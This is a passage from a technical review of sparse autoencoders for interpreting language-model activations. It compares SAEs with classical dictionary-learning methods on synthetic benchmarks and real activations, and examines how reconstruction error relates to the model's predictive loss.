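
In the experiments above on data without correlation or hierarchy, the SAE has at least as many atoms as there are true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think this is unrealistic, since a language model probably has more features than any SAE has atoms. Their benchmark has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average, and they recommend SAEs with only 4,096 atoms. About two-thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Features with the same parent are never active together.

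An SAE with 4,096 atoms cannot contain the whole true dictionary, but it could contain 4,096 of the true features. It would then score an MCC of 1, because the average covers only matched pairs. Minimising reconstruction error may not produce such an SAE, however. Suppose two perpendicular features have coefficients of 1, and a third of the inputs contain only the first, a third only the second and a third both. An SAE with one atom and no bias explains 50% of the total squared length if its atom matches either feature, and 75% if its atom points halfway between them. The best single atom is therefore a mixture, with a cosine of 0.71 to each feature.

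A narrow SAE can therefore have a low MCC even when it reaches the optimum of the reconstruction objective. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept that squared error encourages mixtures at this width, and they regard overcoming this as the benchmark's goal rather than a flaw in it. That is reasonable for anyone designing new SAEs, but the benchmark can't measure how close an SAE is to the optimum, because nobody knows the best 4,096-atom dictionary for these data.

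Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE (L1, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and matching pursuit) on 200 million samples each, with L0 between 15 and 45 and five random seeds per setting. The matching pursuit encoder works like OMP but never refits the earlier coefficients.

The matching-pursuit SAEs had the highest explained variance and some of the poorest atoms and codes. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed poorly but had the best atoms. They were also the best at detecting when a feature was active, with an F1 score of up to about 0.88. (F1 combines the share of detections that are right with the share of active features detected.) Korznikov and colleagues ranked Matryoshka the opposite way on the same benchmark, which suggests that training details matter a great deal. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had modified Matryoshka's auxiliary loss, which revives atoms that never activate,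 and found that this improved its results. They did not test plain TopK, which did best in the other comparison.

To find out why matching pursuit reconstructs well with the wrong atoms, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the number of dimensions from 768 to values between 256 and 1,536, with L0 fixed at 25. Fewer dimensions force the features to overlap more. As the overlap grew, explained variance fell for the other SAEs but rose for matching pursuit, even though its MCC and F1 fell. They conclude that the more flexible encoder exploits accidental overlaps between features.

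The counting argument for random data helps explain this. By Jeong and Kim's formula, 25 of 4,096 atoms can explain at most about 25% of isotropic noise in 1,536 dimensions, 42% in 768 and 81% in 256. So in fewer dimensions, a good choice of atoms can fit more of any input, even one whose features the dictionary lacks. A one-pass encoder gains little from this because it selects atoms without accounting for what the other chosen atoms already explain.

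Another of their experiments bears on the amortisation-gap theorem. They trained logistic regression probes on the true feature labels to detect the 4,096 most frequent features, and the probes reached a mean F1 of 0.974. Each probe is a linear layer followed by a threshold, the same form as one output of an SAE's encoder. A standard encoder can therefore detect almost perfectly which of these features are active in these data, though the theorem still rules out exact coefficients for every code. The SAEs' lower scores must come from something other than the encoder's form, such as their atoms or their training objective.

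### Encoder, dictionary or objective?

The four studies appear to disagree about the cause of failure. O'Neill and colleagues emphasise the encoder, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues the dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues, like Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, stress that good reconstruction doesn't imply the right features. Part of the disagreement comes from their different set-ups. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that FISTA with the true dictionary succeeds once the number of dimensions exceeds about 2k ln(m/k), where k of the m features are active. They checked this for up to 200 features, so the fourth column below is only a guide.

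| Study | True features; active | Dimensions | Dimensions the rule requires | SAE atoms | Measure of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill and colleagues | 16; 3 | 8 | 10 | 16 | correlation of codes, similarity of atoms |
| Barin-Pacela and colleagues, tests with more data | 100; 10 | 47 | 46 | 100 | correlation of codes |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200; 20 | 100 | 203 | 3,200 | cosine of the nearest atom |
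| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384; 34 | 768 | 420 | 4,096 | cosine of matched atoms, F1 |

Blaming the encoder is mostly compatible with blaming the dictionary, because a weak encoder during training may well be the reason the dictionary is poor. In both studies, a better solver did little for most dictionaries that an SAE had already learned, but methods that used a solver during training found better dictionaries, at least at small sizes. The experiment by Nelson and colleagues also supports this explanation, since extra refinement steps during training reduced the error. The evidence is not conclusive, because classical dictionary learning also updates its atoms differently from an SAE.

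Matching-pursuit SAEs are the main counterexample, because they also have a stronger encoder during training but learn worse atoms. The SAE's width may explain this. When the SAE has room for all true features, the true dictionary is an optimum, so better optimisation can lead towards it. If the SAE has only a quarter of the atoms it needs, the optimum may consist of mixtures, and better optimisation can then lead away from the true features. Training matching-pursuit SAEs with 16,384 atoms on the same data would test this, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept the width at 4,096. The lack of a refit in matching pursuit may also contribute.

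How good an SAE looks also depends on the measure. A TopK SAE can have excellent atoms, measured by cosine, but poor codes, measured by correlation, as in the runs with 100 variables. O'Neill and colleagues also found that sparse coding had only slightly lower error than an SAE at the same L0, but its codes agreed clearly better with the true ones. A difference in error that looks negligible can therefore correspond to a substantial difference in features.

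Whether these results apply to language models depends on how closely the synthetic data resemble real activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat their benchmark, *SynthSAEBench*, as a minimum requirement. They argue that an SAE that fails when every feature really is a single direction is unlikely to work on real activations. But synthetic data can also be harder than real data in some ways. Korznikov and colleagues used about half the dimensions that the rule requires. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the features in *SynthSAEBench* overlap as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. If real models have fewer features, or arrange those that occur together so that they interfere less, an SAE could fail the benchmark and still do well on real activations.

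## Rival algorithms compared on real activations

Real activations come with no true dictionary, so researchers compare SAEs with rival methods. If a rival has a lower error on equal terms, the SAE is not optimal, and its optimality gap is at least the difference between the two errors. If no strong rival does better, the SAE is near-optimal in the third sense, meaning that no known method beats it.

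### How to draw and read an L0-MSE frontier

Any method can lower its error by using more atoms per input, so an error is hard to interpret without its L0. Researchers therefore train a method several times, with different values of k or of the penalty λ, and plot each run's MSE against its L0. One run dominates another if it is no worse on either measure and better on at least one. The runs that no other run dominates form the L0-MSE frontier.

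The best possible error at each L0 lies on or below the frontier, but the plot doesn't show how far below. The vertical distance between two methods' curves is a lower bound on the worse method's optimality gap at that L0. This holds only if both methods worked on the same problem, and several details can invalidate the comparison.

Explained variance can be normalised in different ways. The usual formula divides the total squared error by the total variance and subtracts the result from 1. Valentin and colleagues instead compute the explained share for each coordinate of the activation and average the shares. Suppose one coordinate has a variance of 99 and another a variance of 1, and the reconstruction leaves a mean squared error of 1 in each. The usual formula gives 98%, and the average over coordinates gives about 49%.

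Outlier tokens cause a similar problem. In many language models, the first token of a text has a far longer activation than the others. If one activation in 1,000 is 50 times as long as the rest, it accounts for 71% of the total squared length, and a method can score well by fitting that activation and little else. Averaging each activation's relative error avoids this, but it gives very short activations as much weight as long ones. Researchers can also exclude the outliers, provided they exclude the same ones for every method.

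A limit on L0 can apply to each token or to the average over tokens, and the average is the looser condition. If half the inputs are made of one atom and the other half of three, codes with an average L0 of 2 can reproduce every input exactly, while a fixed k of 2 leaves an error on the three-atom inputs. A TopK SAE is therefore at a slight disadvantage when its rivals only have to meet an average.

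L0 also counts a coefficient of 0.00001 the same as a coefficient of 10. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, note that ordinary ReLU SAEs tend to have many weakly active atoms, which raise L0 but barely improve the reconstruction. Their Gated SAE uses a threshold to remove such atoms. They concede that pruning the weak coefficients of an ordinary SAE might close part of the gap between the two.

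The dictionaries should also be equally wide. Rajamanoharan and colleagues matched training compute instead. A Gated SAE needs up to 50% more compute per training step, so they gave the ordinary SAEs 50% more atoms. The extra atoms favour the ordinary SAEs, which makes the Gated SAEs' better results more convincing.

The nominal width can also overstate how many atoms an SAE uses, because some never activate. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained two SAEs with 196,608 atoms each on layer 20 of Google's Gemma-7B, changing only λ between them. They scored each SAE by loss recovered, which measures how well the language model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

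| λ | Atoms that ever activate | L0 | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00003 | 3.1% | 25.2 | 90.7% |
| 0.00007 | 99.6% | 21.3 | 95.7% |

The SAE with the stronger penalty is better on both measures. The other SAE came from a failed training run, and anyone who trained only that one would have underestimated the method. Plotting a frontier therefore requires enough runs per method to reveal such failures.

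Finally, the methods should be trained on the same activations and tested on the same held-out ones. Equal compute matters for choosing which method to use, but not for judging how far an SAE is from the optimum, since a lower error is equally good evidence however long it took to find.

### Three encoders on GPT-2

O'Neill and colleagues compared three methods on the 768-dimensional activations in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. They trained all three on 406 million tokens, with 16,896 atoms each and the same learning rate and L1 penalty. The SAE had the usual one-layer encoder. The MLP encoder had a hidden layer of 8,448 units. The sparse coding method had no encoder and took 100 gradient steps to find the codes for each batch.

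| Method | Normalised squared error | L0 | Atoms that never activate | Median interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| MLP encoder | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Sparse coding | 0.070 | 18.6 after thresholding | none | about 0.6 |

The MLP has lower error and lower L0 than the SAE, and fewer working atoms, about 13,200 against 15,000. So with 16,896 atoms and an average L0 of 35.7, the best possible error is at most 0.055, and the SAE's error is at least 11% above the optimum. Nelson and colleagues' experiment on Pythia-160M gave a similar result for a TopK SAE, whose error was at least 12% above the optimum. However, the MLP's encoder is much larger, with about 149 million weights compared with the SAE's 13 million.

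Neither sparse coding nor the SAE dominates, because sparse coding used 48% fewer atoms per token but had a 15% higher error. Using the same λ doesn't make them comparable, since each method balances error and sparsity differently at a given penalty. To rank them, one would have to train the SAE with a stronger penalty until its L0 also fell to 18.6. If its error were then above 0.070, sparse coding would dominate it.

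The figure of 18.6 also depends on the cut-off for counting coefficients. None of the sparse coding coefficients was exactly zero, so O'Neill and colleagues ignored those below 0.00001. Dropping them hardly changes the reconstruction. Even 16,896 coefficients of that size, the full number, would shift it by only about 0.001 if their atoms pointed in unrelated directions. But a higher cut-off might lower the L0 further, and the SAE's 35.7 may include weak coefficients that the same cut-off would remove. A fair comparison would apply one cut-off to all three methods. O'Neill and colleagues also say they had not optimised their sparse coding for experiments of this size, so sparse coding can probably achieve a lower error than they report.

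Bricken and colleagues worried that a strong encoder might find features the language model can't use. To score interpretability, GPT-4o described each of 500 random atoms per method from the ten tokens that activated it most. A second copy of GPT-4o then used the description to predict which new examples would activate the atom, and the score is the F1 of these predictions. The stronger MLP encoder produced the atoms that were easiest to describe. This counts against the worry, but an atom can be easy to describe even if the model doesn't use it.

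### A stronger encoder on the same dictionary

The MLP learned its own dictionary, so its lower error could come from better codes, better atoms or both. Replacing a trained SAE's encoder while keeping its dictionary isolates the effect of the codes. *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, a 2024 collection of short studies from Google DeepMind, reports an experiment of this kind, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues used the same method that year to find out why Gated SAEs do better.

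In a Gated SAE's encoder, a gate selects the active atoms, and another part, which shares most of its weights with the gate, sets their coefficients. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate, so it no longer shrinks the coefficients. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that Gated SAEs needed only half the L0 of ordinary SAEs for the same loss recovered at many of the places they tested. When they froze an ordinary SAE's directions and learned new scales and offsets for its coefficients, the shrinkage disappeared but most of the gap with Gated SAEs remained, so correcting the shrinkage can't be the main reason for the improvement.

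They then discarded the encoders of both types and computed the codes with gradient pursuit, which works like OMP but replaces the full refit after each new atom with an approximate one that takes less computation. They allowed only non-negative coefficients, as in an SAE. A single dictionary gave a whole frontier, because they could stop the pursuit at any number of atoms.

Gradient pursuit improved on the encoders of both ordinary and Gated SAEs, but it helped ordinary SAEs much more. When it replaced the encoders, the best ordinary dictionary was almost as good as the best Gated one, so much of the Gated SAE's advantage comes from its encoder.

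The best ordinary dictionary for coding activations with 10 atoms each came from an SAE trained at an L0 of about 100, not from one trained at about 10. Ordinary training at low L0 therefore missed a better dictionary that the same method found with a weaker penalty. This means the SAE trained at an L0 of about 10 had a dictionary gap as well as an amortisation gap, at least as measured by loss recovered with this solver. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest that weak coefficients may have inflated the L0 of about 100. If so, the better SAE was sparser than its L0 implied, but its dictionary was still the better one.

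They treat gradient pursuit as a convenient, practical upper limit on what any encoder could do with a given dictionary, but gradient pursuit is greedy and can choose the wrong atoms, so another encoder could do better. They report loss recovered, so their curves don't give the amortisation gap in squared error.

Costa and colleagues (2025) used a pursuit during training as well, in the matching-pursuit SAE. As Barin-Pacela and colleagues describe it, gradient descent trains the dictionary through all the steps of the pursuit. A one-pass encoder counts twice the part that two similar atoms share. The pursuit avoids this because it fits each atom to what the earlier ones left over. The steps have to run one after another, so the encoder makes poor use of a GPU.

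This encoder never revises a coefficient, which makes it less accurate when atoms overlap. An example is an input equal to one atom plus 0.8 times another, where the two atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.5.

| Method | Coefficients | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| One pass, raw inner products | 1.4 and 1.3 | 0.61 |
| Matching pursuit | 1.4 and 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Matching pursuit with a refit (OMP) | 1 and 0.8 | 0 |

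On this dictionary, matching pursuit removes most of the one-pass error, and a refit removes the rest. A trained encoder can learn better encoding weights than the atoms themselves, so the gain on a real SAE may be smaller. Comparing a trained matching-pursuit SAE with a TopK SAE doesn't isolate this gain, because the two SAEs also learn different dictionaries.

### K-SVD at the scale of a language model

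All the methods so far train the dictionary by gradient descent. Valentin and colleagues tested K-SVD, which doesn't. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein published this algorithm for the joint L0 problem in 2006. Stanford AI Lab's blog post on the work compares K-SVD to k-means clustering, except that each input can belong to several clusters at once.

1. Keep the dictionary fixed and code each activation with a greedy method, using at most k atoms.
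2. Take one atom and collect the activations whose codes use it. From each of them, subtract the contributions of all the other atoms.
3. Replace the atom with the single direction that explains most of what is left, and set its coefficients to match. A singular value decomposition gives the exact answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every atom, then go back to step 1.

Step 3 never raises the error, because it chooses the direction and coefficients that best fit the leftovers, but step 1 can if a new greedy code is worse than the old one. Even if the error falls in every round, K-SVD isn't guaranteed to reach the optimum, because it may settle on a dictionary that no single step can improve when a very different dictionary would be much better.

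The original algorithm is far too slow for language models. Valentin and colleagues' version, DB-KSVD, uses plain matching pursuit for the coding step, without a refit. It computes all inner products between atoms in advance, so each pursuit step needs only a look-up and an addition. It also updates many atoms at once, one per processor thread, and uses a new batch of 65,536 activations in each round. With 4,096 atoms and k = 20, a full run takes about 8 minutes, and they estimate that a plain implementation would take over 30 days. Updating atoms simultaneously loses the guarantee of step 3, since each update ignores the others in its group, but the researchers saw little harm in practice.

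The DB-KSVD experiments used activations from Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, with dictionaries of 4,096 and 16,384 atoms and k = 20, 40 and 80. Each run used 2.6 million activations over 40 rounds, compared with the 406 million tokens in O'Neill and colleagues' runs. The error stopped falling after about 20 rounds for both dictionary sizes.

The error curve can flatten before the algorithm reaches the optimum. With 16,384 atoms and k = 20, the average atom appears in only 80 codes per batch, so each update estimates that atom's direction in 2,304 dimensions from 80 activations. The noise in these estimates may keep the error from falling further. Valentin and colleagues found that smaller batches worked better in a fixed amount of time, which leaves open whether larger batches would reach a lower error with more time.

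They compared the resulting dictionaries with published SAEs on six scores from SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs:

- loss recovered;
- sparse probing, which tests whether a classifier can detect a concept from a few atoms;
- autointerpretability, which tests how well an AI-written description predicts when an atom is active;
- absorption, which tests whether the dictionary keeps related concepts apart;
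- spurious correlation removal (SCR), which tests whether removing certain atoms cures a classifier of a deliberately introduced bias;
- RAVEL, which tests whether changing some atoms can alter one attribute of an entity and leave its other attributes alone.

On Gemma-2-2B with 4,096 atoms, DB-KSVD beat the standard ReLU SAE on everything except autointerpretability and one of the sparse probing results. It roughly matched the newer SAE types, except that it was worse on autointerpretability. Results were similar on Pythia-160M and with 16,384 atoms, where DB-KSVD did better on absorption than almost all the SAEs.

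None of the six scores measures reconstruction error, but Valentin and colleagues compared explained variance on DINOv2, a family of image models. They trained DB-KSVD and TopK SAEs with 4,096 atoms on about 1.3 million images, then used matching pursuit to code the images with both dictionaries, so that only the dictionaries differed.

| Model | k | Explained variance, SAE dictionary | Explained variance, DB-KSVD dictionary | Unexplained share, SAE relative to DB-KSVD |
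|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S (384 dimensions) | 16 | 0.749 | 0.801 | 1.26 times |
| DINOv2-S | 32 | 0.812 | 0.875 | 1.50 times |
| DINOv2-S | 64 | 0.866 | 0.942 | 2.31 times |
| DINOv2-B (768 dimensions) | 16 | 0.747 | 0.765 | 1.08 times |
| DINOv2-B | 32 | 0.794 | 0.817 | 1.13 times |
| DINOv2-B | 64 | 0.833 | 0.874 | 1.33 times |

Valentin and colleagues call DB-KSVD and the SAE comparable. The two methods' explained variances look close, but on the smaller model with k = 64 the SAE's dictionary leaves more than twice as much variance unexplained as DB-KSVD's. These SAE dictionaries are not near-optimal for matching pursuit. The test favours DB-KSVD, which trained its atoms for matching pursuit, while the SAE trained its atoms for its own encoder. DB-KSVD also trained with coefficients of either sign, and about half of its coefficients were negative, compared with 5% for the SAE.

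The SAE's atoms were better at isolating concepts. On DINOv2-B with k = 32, a classifier using a single atom per image class reached 0.932 accuracy with the SAE and 0.893 with DB-KSVD. With five atoms per class, accuracy was almost equal, at 0.972 and 0.969. So DB-KSVD, which had the lower error, spread each concept over more atoms.

Valentin and colleagues also measured coherence as each atom's highest cosine similarity with any other atom. On Gemma-2-2B with 4,096 atoms, DB-KSVD's dictionaries were fairly coherent, especially at small k, and a noticeable number of atoms had a near-duplicate with a cosine close to 1. Dictionaries with 16,384 atoms were much less coherent. A Matryoshka structure, which fits each group of atoms to what remains after the earlier groups, also reduced coherence. At 4,096 atoms, it improved autointerpretability and absorption but slightly worsened loss recovered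 and SCR.

The near-duplicates show that DB-KSVD had not reached the optimum. Removing one of two identical atoms does not increase the error, and a different atom in its place can reduce it. The same is approximately true of nearly identical atoms. The measure also misses pairs of opposite atoms, which are just as redundant in DB-KSVD. How much this redundancy increases the error is unknown.

### How large a difference the benchmarks can detect

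Barin-Pacela and colleagues also compared their classical method, dictionary learning with FISTA, with SAEs on language models. They trained it and a TopK SAE, each with 16,384 atoms, on activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They then trained classifiers on the resulting codes for eight text data sets, such as news topics and product reviews.

| Input to the classifier | Mean accuracy, Gemma-2-2B |
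|---|---|
| Codes from classical dictionary learning | 95.79% |
| Raw activations | 95.62% |
| Codes from the TopK SAE | 94.63% |

The classical method beat the SAE on all eight data sets, by 0.31 to 2.24 percentage points. The standard errors over three seeds are about 0.06 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, with 2,048 atoms and only 50,000 training tokens, the classical method scored 92.38%, and both the SAE and the raw activations scored 92.21%.

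These results suggest that the SAE's codes lose some information that a better method keeps. They are weak evidence about the optimum of the reconstruction objective, because they measure classification accuracy, not reconstruction error, and the comparison doesn't hold L0 fixed. TopK sets the number of active atoms, while with FISTA it depends on the penalty. Codes with more active atoms may retain more information for that reason alone.

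Noise limits how much we can learn from any such score. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the SAEBench tests five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. The SAE has about 65,000 atoms and comes from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for the Gemma models. Chanin calculated that two single scores must differ by 3.93 times the standard deviation of the five results before we can trust the difference at 95% confidence.

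| Score | Average on this SAE | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 atom | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, 5 atoms | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| sae-probes (sparse probing on 113 data sets, not 5), 5 atoms | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Autointerpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, causal effect | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| SCR, 10 atoms | 0.174 | 0.031 |
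| SCR, 500 atoms | 0.351 | 0.086 |

These thresholds account only for noise in the test. Scores also vary between training runs of the same method, so comparing methods requires larger differences or several runs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores distinguished the variants with confidence: the four that measure reconstruction, RAVEL's disentanglement score, and sae-probes with one and with five atoms. On several other scores, a different variant won with each of the three seeds. MSE separated SAEs more clearly than any of the benchmark scores.

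SCR has more serious faults. With 500 atoms, SCR scores fell as an SAE trained, and even with 10 atoms they fell during training for two of four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. Chanin also tested SCR on synthetic data with a known dictionary, where a perfect set of codes and atoms scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Chanin advises against using SCR at all, but it is one of the six scores on which Valentin and colleagues base their comparison.

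Sparse probing was a better measure of dictionary quality on the synthetic data. Its accuracy rose with the similarity between learned and true atoms but levelled off early. With 16 atoms, the accuracy for single features was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, although their average similarity to the true atoms ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Two dictionaries can therefore have nearly the same probing score and differ a lot in quality.

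### Does agreement mean that both are near the limit?

The similar scores of K-SVD and SAEs are some evidence for Valentin and colleagues' suggestion that both methods are close to the theoretical limits. K-SVD refits each atom exactly, while an SAE adjusts all its weights in small steps. If each method were stuck in its own poor solution, similar scores would be a coincidence.

But simple coding methods could be limiting both algorithms' results, as could improving a dictionary locally from a random start. DB-KSVD uses matching pursuit without a refit, which is one of the weaker greedy methods. A version with OMP, or with a few steps of exact search on a sample of activations, would be a harder test.

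The SAEBench scores are also too coarse to support the argument. Two methods can score equally on SAEBench and still differ substantially in reconstruction error, and the joint L0 problem defines a theoretical limit only for the error. When Valentin and colleagues compared explained variance directly on the image models, the two methods differed.

There is also direct evidence against the conclusion. Nelson and colleagues' refined encoder had an 11% lower error than a TopK SAE on Pythia-160M, at a width and k that Valentin and colleagues also used for DB-KSVD. O'Neill and colleagues' MLP had a 10% lower error than the SAE on GPT-2, with a lower L0. So if a 10% difference in error matters, SAEs with a one-layer encoder are not near-optimal on language models, even in the third sense. If it doesn't, they may well be, since the unexplained share on GPT-2 only fell from 6.1% to 5.5%.

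A more informative experiment would start K-SVD from a trained SAE's dictionary and run it on the same activations, with the same k. If the error fell below what matching pursuit achieves with the original dictionary, the difference would be a lower bound on the dictionary gap for that coding method. If the error barely fell, the SAE's dictionary would at least be close to a local optimum. Barin-Pacela and colleagues did something similar on synthetic data with 100 variables. Starting from a TopK SAE's dictionary, their classical method raised the correlation with the true codes from 0.87 to 0.94 within five rounds. Starting from a random dictionary, it took about 50 rounds to get as far. On a language model there are no true codes to compare with, but the experiment would need only the reconstruction error.

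## The model's own loss as the measure, and as the training objective

Near-optimality in the fifth sense depends on how well the language model still predicts text when an SAE's reconstructions replace its activations. This test also gives new evidence on the third sense, because SAEs trained with an objective based on the model's predictions do much better on it than SAEs trained to minimize squared error.

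### Measuring the damage

In nearly all studies, researchers replace each activation x at the SAE's layer with its reconstruction x̂, run the remaining layers, and compare the model's predictions with the original ones.

Cross-entropy loss is the average of −ln q, where q is the model's probability for the token that actually comes next. KL divergence compares the original distribution p over all possible next tokens with the new distribution q. It is the sum of p ln(p/q) over those tokens, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

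Cross-entropy and KL divergence can give different results. Suppose the original model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and with the SAE they become 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token comes next, the cross-entropy is unchanged, but the KL divergence is 0.42.

A raw increase in loss is hard to judge, so many studies report loss recovered. Rajamanoharan and colleagues define it as

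$$\text{loss recovered}=1-\frac{L_{\text{SAE}}-L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{original}}},$$

where each L is a cross-entropy loss and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when a vector of zeros replaces the activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0%.

The score depends on the baseline. Suppose the original loss is 2.0 and the loss with the SAE is 2.3. If zeroing the activation raises the loss to 12.0, the SAE scores 97%. If the baseline is the mean activation, with a loss of 7.0, the same SAE scores 94%. Against the zero baseline, even an SAE that raised the loss to 3.0 would score 90%.

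For the same model, layer and baseline, the loss-recovered score ranks SAEs in the same order as the raw loss, but it makes the differences between them look small. The two SAEs on Gemma-7B that recovered 90.7% and 95.7% of the loss are only 5 points apart, yet the worse one added more than twice as much loss. The close loss-recovered scores of DB-KSVD and the newer SAEs could also hide large relative differences in added loss.

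Gao and colleagues proposed converting the extra loss into training compute by finding how much compute an ordinary language model would need to reach the same loss as the model with the SAE inserted. In 2024, they put an SAE with 16 million atoms into OpenAI's GPT-4. The SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss by the formula above, but a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute would have the same resulting loss.

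The two figures are compatible because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If ten times as much compute divides the loss by 1.12, reaching a loss of 2.0 takes 17 times as much compute as reaching 2.3. The SAE that recovered 97% raises the loss from 2.0 to 2.3, so the model performs like one trained with about 6% of the original compute.

Replacing more of the model does more damage. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) cites work from the same year that replaced whole MLP layers with transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input. The resulting models matched the original's output only about half the time, even for fairly simple behaviour. By these measures, SAEs and transcoders have not been near-optimal in the fifth sense.

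### Why squared error and loss can disagree

A short calculation shows which reconstruction errors harm the predictions. Let e = x̂ − x be the error. If e is small, the later layers change the logits, the scores that the model turns into probabilities, by about Je, where J is a matrix of derivatives. *Resting Neurons, Active Insights* (2025) expands the KL divergence in the change of the logits. The constant term is zero because a distribution has no divergence from itself. The linear term is zero because the KL divergence is at its minimum there. The first term left is quadratic, and in terms of e it gives

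$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,e^\top F e,\qquad F=J^\top\big(\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)J.$$

F is the Fisher information matrix. The formula is half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability, so it is zero for an error that raises all the logits equally.

Squared error is eᵀe, so minimising it is the same as minimising this KL only if F is a multiple of the identity matrix. Squared error treats all directions as equally important to the model.

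For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates and the model assigns equal probability to two possible next tokens. Changing the first coordinate by 1 changes the difference between their logits by 2, while changing the second by 1 changes it by 0.2.

| Error | Squared error | KL from the formula | Exact KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in the first coordinate | 1 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| 1 in the second coordinate | 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
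| 2 in the second coordinate | 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The first two errors have the same length, but one produces almost 90 times the KL of the other. Suppose the activation is (1, 2), the atoms are the two axes and k = 1. Keeping the second coordinate gives the lowest squared error, 1 instead of 4, but keeping the first better preserves the model's predictions, with a KL of 0.02 instead of 0.43.

Olmo, Wilson and colleagues argue in *Features that Make a Difference* that ordinary SAEs neglect features that have small values but strongly influence the output, because they are trained on activations alone. Their Gradient SAE modifies the TopK SAE to also use gradients, which indicate how much the output depends on the activation.

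For activations, J and p change from token to token, and so does F. If F were the same for every token, one could multiply all activations by its matrix square root and solve the ordinary dictionary learning problem on the result, with the same algorithms and lower bounds. *Optimal Formats for Weight Quantisation* (2025) makes a similar simplification for rounding errors in a model's weights by reducing F to one average value for each block of weights, so that the KL becomes a weighted squared error.

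The formula also assumes small errors. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, moved activations in GPT-2 Small along straight lines. The KL typically stayed low at first and then rose roughly in proportion to the distance, whereas the formula predicts that it grows with the square of the distance. So the formula explains why errors in some directions matter more than in others, but it may poorly estimate the damage from an error as large as an SAE's.

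### How well squared error predicts the loss

Among similar SAEs, squared error predicts the model's loss well. When Gao and colleagues held L0 fixed and changed only the number of atoms, they found that KL divergence and the increase in cross-entropy each followed a clean power law with MSE.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, split SAE errors on Gemma-2-9B into the part that a linear function of the activation can predict and the rest. Adding each part back to the reconstruction separately reduced the extra loss roughly in proportion to the part's size, although the linear part may have mattered slightly more than expected.

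The relationship between MSE and the model's loss is weaker across different kinds of SAE. Gao and colleagues found that TopK SAEs gave a lower loss than other types at the same MSE. When they raised k in trained TopK SAEs well above its training value, the MSE became much worse, but the loss was less affected.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports opposite rankings of two methods by KL and by explained variance. One method kept only some of the neurons in the MLP layers of Gemma 3 4B and applied a trained linear map to their output. It achieved a lower KL than transcoders but left substantially more variance unexplained. Adding further terms to the reconstruction explained more variance without improving the KL, so some of what the transcoders reconstructed was irrelevant to the model's predictions.

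Explained variance can also mislead when comparing models of different sizes. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a personal research log, reports that at a fixed sparsity, explained variance in middle layers can be higher in larger models even though the SAE preserves the model's behaviour less well. The log attributes this to the larger models' higher activation variance, which makes the same error a smaller share of the total variance. It presents the result as one common case and does not fit a general scaling law.

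### Are SAE errors worse than random errors?

In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether SAE errors are especially harmful by comparing the SAE's reconstruction of each GPT-2 Small activation with a random point at the same distance from the original. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions more in every layer, with 2.2 to 4.5 times the KL divergence. Shrinkage didn't explain the difference. The difference also remained when Gurnee replaced only one token's activation, so it wasn't just caused by errors accumulating over a text.

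Gurnee called the errors pathological. Because they seemed systematic, reducing the squared error further might not make SAEs more faithful to the model.

However, random directions may be too easy a comparison. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and the model is probably most sensitive to the directions with the most variation. A random error is spread evenly over all directions, including many that hardly affect the loss. Suppose the loss is equally sensitive to errors in a quarter of the dimensions and unaffected by errors in the rest. By the quadratic formula, an error confined to that quarter raises the loss four times as much as a random error of the same length. A ratio like Gurnee's could therefore arise without any special fault in the SAE.

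Lee and Heimersheim reproduced Gurnee's result and then tested this explanation. They generated random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and used the difference between two such vectors as the direction of the error. An earlier study had moved each activation towards a random one, but that subtracts part of the original activation, which is harmful in itself.

The new baseline generally gave a KL much closer to that of the SAE errors. In layer 6, the two were nearly equal for SAEs with a range of L0 values. Engels and colleagues summarise this as the effect disappearing, which is a little too strong, since Lee and Heimersheim found considerable variation between layers and did not explain it.

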